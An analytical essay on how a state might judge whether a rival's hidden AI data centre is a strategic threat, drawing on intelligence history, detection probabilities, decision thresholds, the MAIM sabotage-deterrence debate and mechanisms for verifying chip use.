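Some analysts disliked the new emphasis on what countries "could" develop. In its public summary of the estimate, the CIA (1999) recorded their view that this gave implausible developments too much credence. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) objected that the estimate assumed no significant political or economic change, and so might have overestimated threats from the Third World. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, thought the change inflated the threat. In *Rumsfeld Reprise* (2003), he pointed out that the "could" statements came first and the more modest forecasts appeared much later. Five years after the commission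 reported, none of the new missile states had tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one. By then the report and the North Korean launch had helped to end the treaty that limited missile defences, and spending on such defences had risen enormously.

Thielmann was right about how people read the estimates, but his five-year test is weaker than it looks. The commissioners counted five years from a decision to build the missile, and nobody in Washington knew whether or when North Korea or Iran had decided. This also meant that hardly anything could have proved the commissioners wrong, since they could always reply that the country had not yet decided. Thielmann accepted that the commissioners might have misjudged these states' intentions, their speed, or both.

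North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, almost 22 years after the 1995 estimate. Iran had not tested one by then, and Iraq never did. So the 15-year forecast that the commission attacked was correct, although the analysts had no good reason to be certain of it. The commissioners were right that a programme could produce surprises but wrong to suggest that the danger was close. A forecast that took account of what these countries were likely to do was more accurate.

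### Soviet biological weapons

North Korea eventually had to fly its missiles where everybody could see them, but a biological weapons programme never has to reveal itself like that. The Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, in 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The armed forces had five microbiological facilities. Nearly 50 other institutes and plants did weapons work under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

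Western governments had clues about the Soviet biological weapons programme, but they learned its full size only from its own senior staff. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. The Soviet authorities blamed infected meat, and some American scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four main institutes, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013).

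The Soviet leadership had set up Biopreparat about 15 years, or 180 months, before Pasechnik defected. If Western agencies had had a 3 per cent chance each month of learning how big the programme was, it would have stayed hidden that long only about one time in 240. With a 1 per cent chance, it would have done so about one time in six. The monthly chance was therefore probably 1 per cent or less, even though the programme was enormous. This is one case, and people know it well partly because the secret lasted so long, so 1 per cent may be too low for an ordinary programme. But State A shouldn't assume that a big programme is easy to find if it sits inside institutions that have an ordinary reason to exist.

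### Why some technologies resist inspection

State A could ask to inspect the site, as governments do under some arms treaties. Whether inspections work depends a good deal on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that almost all technology has both civil and military uses, and that two features determine how much trouble this causes.

They call the first feature distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military uses from civil ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether civil and military versions go through the same development, where the owner puts them, and how quickly the owner could convert one to the other. A battleship's thick armour and big guns make it easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. Inspectors have to look more closely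 when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

The second is integration, or how widely a country uses the technology in its armed forces and economy. Inspectors of a widely used technology may learn about much more than the treaty covers. Governments tolerate inspections of nuclear plants partly because nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector who sees everything in an enrichment plant learns little about the rest of the country's forces.

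If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is also widely used, inspectors need to see more than the government can safely show them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. In the late 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. The Reagan administration later told Congress that inspections close enough to verify a ban would reveal too much about other American systems.

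Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to tell apart from space rockets. A proposed American-Soviet freeze failed in the 1960s, partly because the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for both. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, unlike the space rockets, and the two governments agreed limits without any inspections. This is good evidence for the theory because the technology changed while the rivalry stayed much the same, though spy satellites also improved in those years.

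Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies over 29 periods, but only five of these periods fell in the dead zone. They include biological weapons after 1953 among the five. Governments signed a treaty on those weapons, but it had no means of checking compliance. Another of the five covers motor vehicles, which doesn't show much because few governments can have wanted to ban them.

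They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Any sign that a system is for military use would probably lie deep in its code, and a government that let inspectors read the code might reveal how its other systems work. To establish the site's purpose, inspectors would have to look at the models and the data. If the site only translates intercepted messages, the data would show which messages State B can intercept, and State B would refuse. It would also refuse if it were training a frontier model, so its refusal would do little to help State A tell which explanation is right.

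The theory applies less well to limits on the amount of computing, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without reading any code. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that once chips are in monitored buildings, inspectors can keep checking them however small a forbidden project becomes. Undeclared chips are the weak point, and they get harder to find as projects shrink.

### How quickly AI projects are shrinking and speeding up

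The computing needed to reach a given ability falls three- to sixfold a year on the main estimates, though one sceptic puts it at about 1.3-fold. State B's 30 megawatts could train a model comparable to many leading ones of 2026 in about 90 days. A 10-megawatt site, roughly the smallest that satellites reliably detect, could do the same in 90 days starting four years from now if the computing needed falls 1.3-fold a year, one year from now if it falls threefold, and about seven months from now if it falls sixfold. Better chips would shorten these waits, if State B can get them.

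A smaller site can hide among far more data centres of similar size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They also compare proposals for international agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. State B's site could do $10^{24}$ operations in a day but would need more than two and a half years for $10^{27}$. Once the chips are running, State A has no useful warning time if a dangerous model takes $10^{24}$ operations, but plenty if it takes $10^{27}$.

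The resources needed to reach a given level of AI ability fall over time, which makes it easy for a rival to hide a programme that matches last year's abilities. This helps much less if the rival wants to be ahead, because the frontier keeps moving.

State B could also spread its training over several buildings. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on machines across three continents. This showed that the method works, but the training took only roughly $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. State B's 90-day run used about 1,500 times as many, so the result did not show that the method works at the frontier. Koopmanschap and Barten list such training among the trends that will make limits harder to enforce, but do not estimate how fast it is improving. There is less evidence about the speed of this trend than about any of the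 other ways in which AI projects are becoming easier to hide.

Spreading a programme over many sites gives a rival more places to discover it. If State B splits its 30 megawatts into ten sites of 3 megawatts, satellites will probably miss them all, but each site needs a lease, a power connection, guards and staff who might talk. If State A has a 0.3 per cent chance each month of finding any given site, its chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 3 per cent, the same as for a single large site with a 3 per cent chance of being found. Splitting the programme therefore helps State B hide it only if each small site is more than ten times as hard to find as the large one. Each may well be that much harder to find by satellite, but probably not through people who talk, such as electricians.

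AI also speeds up the research itself. The best single measure of this comes from METR, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in November 2026 as a year earlier. If State B's programme sped up equally, 36 months of work would take 18, and State A's chance of finding it in time would fall from 60 per cent to 31. Another doubling would cut the work to nine months and the chance to 9 per cent.

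State B would probably gain less than Anthropic, because it has far fewer chips to spare for running agents. A programme that became only a quarter faster would take about 29 months, and State A's chance would fall from 60 to 50 per cent.

AI can also help the searchers, for example by sorting satellite pictures and shipping records. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) examine this race between hiding and finding for nuclear programmes. They score a state's ability to hide a programme, starting at 20, and everyone else's ability to find it, starting at 50, and track the gap. They assume that hiding improves smoothly, because companies keep making better general-purpose tools, and that finding improves in jumps after a crisis. For instance, international inspectors got broader powers only after a large secret programme was discovered in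 Iraq in 1991.

The two writers wisely present the scores as an aid to thinking, not a forecast, since the starting numbers and the shapes of the curves largely decide the outcome. But the past jumps did happen, and they suggest that State A's monthly chance of detection might stay at 3 per cent for years while programmes get shorter, and rise only after a nasty surprise.

### The argument over latent capability

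In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that Yugoslavia would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. The country had none, but it had reactors and a small plant for extracting plutonium. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, opens with this threat. A state has a latent capability when it could quickly build something it has not yet built. Fuhrmann argues that a latent capability can give a state some of the influence of a real weapon, but can also make a dangerous situation worse, since neighbours may want to attack before the weapon is finished.

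People who worry about speed conclude that governments must plan against latent capability. The Rumsfeld commissioners in effect recommended this when they urged the government to review every policy that relied on long warning. In 1999 the CIA applied the idea to rockets, reasoning that a country that can launch satellites could turn its launcher into a long-range missile with little chance of anybody noticing before the first test, so analysts should treat the launcher as a potential missile. On this view, State A should prepare for what State B's 30,000 chips can do, because by the time it knows what State B is using them for, the work may be over.

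The opposing view is that latent capability is becoming too common to identify a threat. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies such as AI, governments may do better to agree on rules for behaviour than to limit what others possess. They are writing about treaties, but the same reasoning applies to intelligence. Suppose 40 states interest State A, and four of them would use a strong hacking model against it. While such models are scarce, eight states have one, including three of the four dangerous states. A state with a model then has a 38 per cent chance of being dangerous, against 10 per cent for a state picked at random. Once 36 states have such models, including all four dangerous ones, the chance that a state with a model is dangerous falls to 11 per cent, and State A learns almost nothing from finding that a state has one.

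Short warning time is the strongest reason to plan early. Against a nine-month programme, State A can rely only on what it did before it detected anything. That can include repairs to its own networks, which work even if nobody finds the site, but not sabotage or sanctions, which need a target.

Planners go wrong when they use latent capability to judge who is dangerous. In 1995 American analysts thought India, Israel and Japan could each build an intercontinental missile within as little as five years if they wanted to, and that North Korea probably couldn't build a working one in 15. The analysts did not rank countries by latent capability, which would have put three friendly countries above North Korea. Even in 1999 the CIA wrote in its paper that space launchers had missile potential "especially in the hands of countries hostile to the United States", which is a judgement of intention.

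It can also frighten the other side. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet leaders did not believe it. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), an article about Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the Soviet programme, reports that American intelligence had spread false stories suggesting that the US work continued in secret. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this belief may have led to the huge Soviet expansion in anthrax production. If so, by preparing for a programme the United States could have been hiding, Soviet leaders created a danger that the United States then had to plan against.

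Judging by behaviour has an equally serious weakness. In 1972 the Soviet Union's most visible act on biological weapons was to sign a treaty banning them. Anyone who relied on that would have judged the country harmless just as its programme began to grow. Vaynman and Volpe admit that a government which watches only behaviour can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. They think this may be tolerable, but whether it is again depends on how much harm a single attack could do.

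Much of the dispute depends on whether latent capability is becoming common, and for AI that depends on the ability. Abilities that the leading companies had at least six months ago are already common, because anyone can download a model that has them and run a few copies without a hidden data centre. For those abilities the second view is right, and the fact that State B has the chips should hardly change State A's opinion of it.

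The first view holds up better at the frontier. Very few organisations can build the best models, computing power still limits the rest, and a state that reached the frontier secretly could use its model before others had repaired the flaws the model finds. State B's site is somewhere between the two, since it has perhaps a 30 per cent chance of coming within six months of the frontier if that is its aim. State A therefore still learns something from knowing that the site has 30,000 chips in one place, though less each year if the computing needed keeps falling.

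The behaviour most worth watching for is the preparation a state must do between having a model and using it. To attack a power grid, State B would need to learn how that grid works, and its first attempts to explore it might appear in the operators' records months before any attack. State A can search for those traces without knowing whether the model came from a hidden site, a theft or a public download.

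## Combining the judgements and deciding when to act

State A's analysts think there is a 54 per cent chance that State B built its hidden site to develop a frontier model, and a 30 per cent chance that such an attempt would succeed within a year. The chance that State B built the site for this purpose and will succeed within a year is therefore about 16 per cent. The analysts have to explain that figure to ministers, who must decide whether it justifies confronting State B.

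### Reporting probability and confidence

Ministers need to know how probable the danger is and how well founded that estimate is, but analysts often blur the two. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) examined 379 declassified American national estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16 gave any probability in numbers, even loosely, and 200 considered a single possibility without explaining any alternative.

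The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme defined both probability and confidence at the front. But its main judgements used "confidence" 19 times to express how probable something was, and never gave both a probability and a level of confidence for the same judgement. The agencies judged with "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a reader couldn't tell whether that meant a 20 per cent or a 60 per cent chance that Iran had restarted it.

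An analyst can be highly confident that a tossed coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, because a closer look at the coin would hardly change the figure. State A's estimate of 54 per cent is much less secure, because it falls to 32 per cent if the analysts decide that State B would have hidden its researchers' movements more carefully.

The American agencies' analytic standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, has since 2015 told analysts not to put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It also ties phrases to ranges of probability. A "roughly even chance" is 45 to 55 per cent, "unlikely" is 20 to 45, and "very unlikely" is 5 to 20. On that model, State A's analysts could write:

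> There is a roughly even chance (54 per cent) that State B built the site to develop a frontier model, and it is very unlikely (16 per cent) to produce one there within a year. We have low confidence in both figures, because they rest largely on the disappearance of a few researchers and on guesses about the skill of a team we have not observed.

The analysts should keep the numbers in their assessment. If the 16 per cent rose to 27 per cent, the wording would change only from "very unlikely" to "unlikely", and readers could take either phrase as a reason to do nothing.

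Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn against judging analysts by how often they are right. Suppose an analyst thinks one outcome has a 60 per cent chance and the other 40, and her score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs. She can expect 0.52 points if she reports those probabilities, but 0.6 if she predicts the more likely outcome with certainty, so the scoring rewards false certainty. An analyst in State A who cared only about a good record would report that the site is no threat, and would be right 84 per cent of the time.

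They prefer to set out every outcome with its probability and consequences. Of the 379 estimates, only one, on the crisis in the Soviet Union in 1990, gave numerical probabilities for more than two outcomes. A similar table for State B's site would look like this:

| Outcome after a year | Probability | Consequence for State A |
|---|---|---|
| The site does commercial computing | 18% | Its export controls are leaking |
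| The site does a limited military or intelligence job | 29% | Its rival is better informed |
| State B tries to build a frontier model and fails | 38% | Little immediate danger, but State B may try again |
| State B builds a model within about six months of the frontier | 16% | Serious danger to its networks and infrastructure |

(Rounding takes the total to 101.)

### The decision threshold

Confronting State B could mean public accusations and sanctions, or an attack on the site. Ministers can make two mistakes. They can confront State B when there was no danger (a false alarm), or leave it alone when there was (a miss). Suppose they think a miss would cost four times as much as a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of danger, they should confront State B when

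$$4p > 1 - p$$

which means when *p* is greater than 20 per cent. At 16 per cent, State A should not confront State B.

Simpler rules give a different answer. Planners who assume the worst about intent treat the strategic purpose as certain and use only the 30 per cent chance of success. Those who assume that State B can do whatever it wants use only the 54 per cent chance that it wants a frontier model. Both figures are above 20 per cent, so both rules favour confrontation.

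| Method | Chance of strategic purpose | Chance of success | Probability of danger | Confront above 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate both | 54% | 30% | 16% | No |
| Assume the worst about intent | 100% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Assume State B is able | 54% | 100% | 54% | Yes |
| Estimate both, with faster progress | 54% | 50% | 27% | Yes |

Replacing an uncertain figure with 100 per cent always overstates the danger, and the two rules overstate it by different amounts. Friedman and Zeckhauser call the general mistake probability neglect, meaning that analysts concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and give too little thought to how likely it is.

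The last row of the table shows that the more careful method can also favour confrontation. If AI progress speeds up enough to raise State B's chance of success from 30 to 50 per cent, the probability of danger rises to 27 per cent, even though State A's view of what State B wants hasn't changed. With the purpose still at 54 per cent, a 37 per cent chance of success is enough to favour confrontation. State A's analysts had already found that a more generous view of the skill of State B's staff would raise the chance of success to 42 per cent, which puts the probability of danger at 23 per cent.

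### How far the answer depends on the costs

The four-to-one ratio is the ministers' judgement, and they may have little basis for it. If a miss is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is $1/(1+r)$.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Estimate both (16%) | With faster progress (27%) | Worst about intent (30%) | State B is able (54%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No | No | No | Yes |
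| 2 | 33% | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | 20% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 17% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 14% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 9% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under all four estimates, confrontation is the better choice once a miss is a little more than five times as bad as a false alarm. A government that fears losing its power grid could easily consider a miss ten times as bad, and then a careful estimate of intent would not change its decision here. At lower ratios, the estimate of intent can determine whether it should confront the rival.

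The calculation also depends on what the ministers count as a false alarm. So far it has counted the 38 per cent chance that State B is trying to build a frontier model but would have failed. Confronting a government that was planning something hostile is surely a smaller mistake than confronting one that was translating messages. If the first mistake is half as bad as the second, confronting State B and leaving it alone have almost exactly the same expected harm, about 0.65 times that of a full false alarm. If the first mistake does no harm, State A should confront State B.

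Responses with smaller downsides have lower thresholds. If repairing its own networks would take resources worth a twentieth of what State A would lose from a miss, and would prevent most of that loss, a probability of 16 per cent is easily enough to justify the repairs. State A can therefore start them while it decides whether to confront its rival.

Low confidence is a reason to look for more evidence before deciding, if there is time. Leaving State B alone now has an expected loss of about 0.65 false alarms. If an official in State B could tell State A for certain whether the site was meant for a frontier model, State A would confront State B only if it was, and the expected loss would fall to 0.38. If instead an engineer could tell State A for certain whether an attempt to train a frontier model there would succeed, the expected loss would fall to 0.14. Under these assumptions, learning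 about ability reduces the expected loss by nearly twice as much as learning about purpose. No engineer could be certain about a training run in advance, so the real reduction would be smaller, but State A should probably put more effort into finding out how good the team is.

### Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war

The threshold is calculated as if State B's conduct were fixed, but State B decides whether to build a hidden site partly by guessing how State A will respond. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro modelled both decisions in their article *Known Unknowns*, which they summarised in a 2013 blog post.

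In one model, a state can invest in a weapon that would shift the balance of power in its favour. The investment is expensive and takes effect only after a delay, during which the state's rival can attack to stop it.

Suppose the rival can see any investment as soon as it begins. If the resulting shift in power would be worth a war to prevent, the rival's threat to attack is believable, and the first state doesn't invest because it would lose its money and be attacked. If the shift would be too small to be worth a war, the rival accepts it. Transparency therefore prevents war however large the possible shift in power.

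If State A sees State B's investments only some of the time, State B may gamble on finishing a weapon before anybody notices, so that State A has to accept it as a fait accompli. Suppose, for illustration, that State B would gain 50 from finishing a frontier model unseen and lose 100 if State A discovered the project and attacked. If State A has a 3 per cent chance of discovering it each month, a 36-month project would stay hidden a third of the time, and State B would lose 50 on average by trying. A nine-month project would stay hidden 76 per cent of the time, and State B would gain 14 on average. Faster development therefore makes the gamble more attractive and gives State A less time to respond.

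State A knows that State B is tempted to build in secret, so finding nothing can't reassure it. It will sometimes attack on suspicion, and some of those attacks will hit a state that has built nothing. Debs and Monteiro conclude that war becomes more likely as a state's information about its rival gets worse, and as the feared shift in power grows relative to the losses from a preventive war.

Effective strikes make a state more likely to hit a harmless site. Suppose State B's success would do State A 100 units of harm, and a strike would do State A 20 units of harm whatever the site is for. If the strike is certain to stop the project, it is worth making whenever the probability that the project is dangerous is above 20 per cent. If it works only half the time, the probability has to be above 40 per cent. A state that strikes as soon as the probability reaches its threshold will therefore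 hit a harmless site 80 per cent of the time with the reliable strike and 60 per cent with the unreliable one.

Debs and Monteiro used the model to explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. In a preventive war, North Korea could have done great damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, whereas the American government expected to lose little in a war with Iraq. After the attacks of September 2001, the government also had less faith that its agencies would detect threats in time. It demanded incontrovertible evidence that Iraq had disarmed, which inspectors couldn't supply.

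They call the invasion a clear example of the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the government should treat an unlikely but very damaging event as if it were certain. In terms of State A's threshold, acting at 1 per cent makes sense only if a miss does at least 99 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The model is not an argument for war. Debs and Monteiro used the same reasoning to oppose a preventive strike on Iran, arguing that it would be costly and would probably not end Iran's programme.

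### Lake's response

David Lake, a political scientist whose explanation of the Iraq War they had criticised, replied on the same blog, The Duck of Minerva. He agreed with much of the model but thought it left out what had gone wrong in this case.

Lake argued that nearly everyone in the American government had been "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing banned weapons, and they were wrong. He thought the government had stopped considering the possibility that there was no weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro had assumed that Washington attacked because it could not rule out a programme, so their model can't explain a war that resulted from mistaken certainty.

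He also thought that Saddam Hussein had kept others guessing to deter both Iran and a possible revolt by Iraq's Shia majority. Debs and Monteiro replied that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade before the invasion, so this can't explain why it happened when it did.

Finally, Lake said that the Bush administration had defined success as removing Saddam and ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. He suspected that it ignored this cost deliberately, because a realistic estimate would have reduced public support. In a further reply, Debs and Monteiro said that their theory was never meant to be a complete account of the war.

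Lake's objections apply to State A's calculation. Ministers who are convinced that State B is hostile will in effect replace the 54 per cent estimate with 100 per cent. If they also forget the aftermath of a confrontation, they will underestimate the harm a false alarm does. If that harm is really twice what they assumed, the ratio falls from four to two and the threshold rises to 33 per cent, so even the 27 per cent estimate no longer justifies confrontation. The calculation can still help, because ministers have to write these numbers down, so others can challenge them.

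### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. The three argue that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, so each will sabotage any project that seems to be heading towards it. Powers that expect this sabotage have little to gain from starting such a project. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

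*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a ladder of responses. A state begins by spying on a rival's developers. It may then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. The last steps are missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. The paper advises governments to make the ladder clear to each other in advance and to build data centres far from cities.

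MAIM resembles the transparent case in Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a rival can see a project and stop it. It will keep the peace only if governments can see each other's projects well enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are optimistic about this, writing that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That is probably true of the largest ones, but nobody can confidently rule out hidden sites of the size State B has built.

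In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because new methods can make as much difference. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to detect, and in many laboratories at once. The spying itself could cause a crisis, since a state that watches a rival's project closely may also be stealing from it.

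Arnold imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Sabotage would then provoke retaliation over a threat that did not exist. He also describes a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to.

This can happen even when the sabotage is undramatic. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives an attacker cover. Suppose that secret sabotage does State A 5 units of harm, on the scale where State B's success would do it 100, and that it works half the time. It is then worth attempting at any probability above 10 per cent. State A would sabotage State B's site today, on a 16 per cent suspicion, although there is nearly an even chance that the site has no strategic purpose.

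David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development, makes a related objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks and his co-writers say that the threat of sabotage gives governments the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis argues that a government can't credibly threaten to punish an activity it can't detect, and that it would need the inspections to detect it.

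Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers watch training closely and can return to a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, the two sides sabotaged each other constantly and neither stopped. If confronting State B prevents only half the harm, State A's threshold rises from 20 to 33 per cent, which is a reason to be more patient than the first calculation suggested.

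In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, Barnett and Scher argue that such a standoff stays stable only while governments can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. Companies' security would have to keep out criminals but not foreign spies. They think this probably holds while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but could change.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to build superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that governments will be tempted to attack anyway, so it is better to agree on an escalation ladder and improve inspections than to leave each side guessing. They expect the decisive stage, when AI systems do all the research on their successors, to last months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does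 not need exact limits, since the United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down its power grid.

This is a fair answer to critics who blame MAIM for tensions that it didn't create. It is less useful to State A, which has to decide about one building whose purpose it doesn't know. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a rival confirms its "belligerent intentions" if it protects its project against sabotage and refuses to be open about it. But a frightened state would also protect its data centres, and a state with an ordinary military secret would also refuse to open them. Iraq, for example, refused inspectors for years while it had no banned weapons.

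### Inspection instead of inference

State A would have to guess less if it could inspect the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check each other's compliance. It recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards over hunting for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers may learn to spread training over many buildings.

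Inspectors could start at once by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, chips could report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. Most of the other methods Scher and Thiergart describe need years of development.

One method that needs little new technology would suit State B's site well. Engineers would divide its 30,000 chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the words that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when training a big model together. Inspectors would have to check the cables but not read any code or data. State B could go on translating intercepted messages without revealing which ones it had, so it would have less reason to refuse than if inspectors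 wanted to see its models.

This method is weaker now that running models has become a large part of improving them. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on the first stage of training, whose share of the leading American companies' computing has since fallen steeply. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the slow connections allow the kind of computing needed to produce them. State B might therefore do part of the later training under the limit, or just run a stolen model.

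*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking compliance with a ban on certain AI research. Eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, and five at the use of declared chips. The other three would limit the spread of models, methods and data. Scher notes that some, such as public warnings from leaders that secret work is a serious offence, help to build trust but don't check anything.

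| Mechanism | What it could show State A | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Chips that State B never declared |
| Chips report their own location | The same, without regular visits | Older chips, and any whose secret key State B has extracted |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The site can't easily train a large model | Other sites, and the running of finished models |
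| AI systems review code and training runs | A declared project uses no forbidden methods | Everything on unmonitored chips |
| Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | A secret project exists | A project whose few staff are loyal or afraid |

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because checks on chip use cover only the chips inspectors know about. A second gap is very small-scale research. He cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations in two well-known models, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

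For covert projects, Scher has most faith in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. He suggests as a model an American scheme for reporting financial fraud, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Insiders who talked also gave Western governments their best information about the Soviet biological weapons programme. But Scher expects AI systems to do more and more of the research, which would leave fewer people who could inform on a project. Informants could therefore become less useful just as secret projects speed up.

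Governments could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors visit any site in a member state at short notice and gives the host no right to refuse. No government has ever used this power, so it is hard to say how well it would work against a determined state.

Inspection would not replace inference, since ordinary intelligence work is among the 28 mechanisms. It could make inference much easier, because a site that a government should have declared and didn't is more suspicious than one it never had to declare. Suppose a treaty made commercial and ordinary military owners a tenth as likely to leave a site like State B's undeclared, but made no difference to a secret frontier project. With the same false roof and missing researchers, the probability of a strategic purpose would be 92 per cent instead of 54. Multiplied by a 30 per cent chance of success, that gives 28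 per cent, which is above the threshold.

If the treaty covered only commercial sites, the same evidence would give 64 per cent, and a probability of danger of 19 per cent. The probability of the ordinary military explanation would also rise, from 29 to 34 per cent, because military owners would still have no duty to declare the site. State A would therefore learn more from a treaty that let State B declare its military sites without describing what they do.

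### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The United States and China have no treaty of this kind. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The agreement also included a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

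Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control".

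TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise is about how armies use AI, so a government could keep it and still build a frontier model in secret. According to published accounts, neither side has agreed to declare its data centres or admit inspectors.

The competition over chips has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the new rules work, a hidden programme will find it harder to rent computing power that satellite images can't link to it. The rules will also give ordinary Chinese companies another reason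 to hide the chips they have, which makes a secret data centre weaker evidence of a military purpose.

A government in State A's position could still use an incident channel to ask about a suspicious site before confronting anyone. State A would learn nothing from a denial, but an offer to let inspectors install slow connections between the chips would be useful evidence, because State B could hardly make that offer if it needed the site to train a frontier model.
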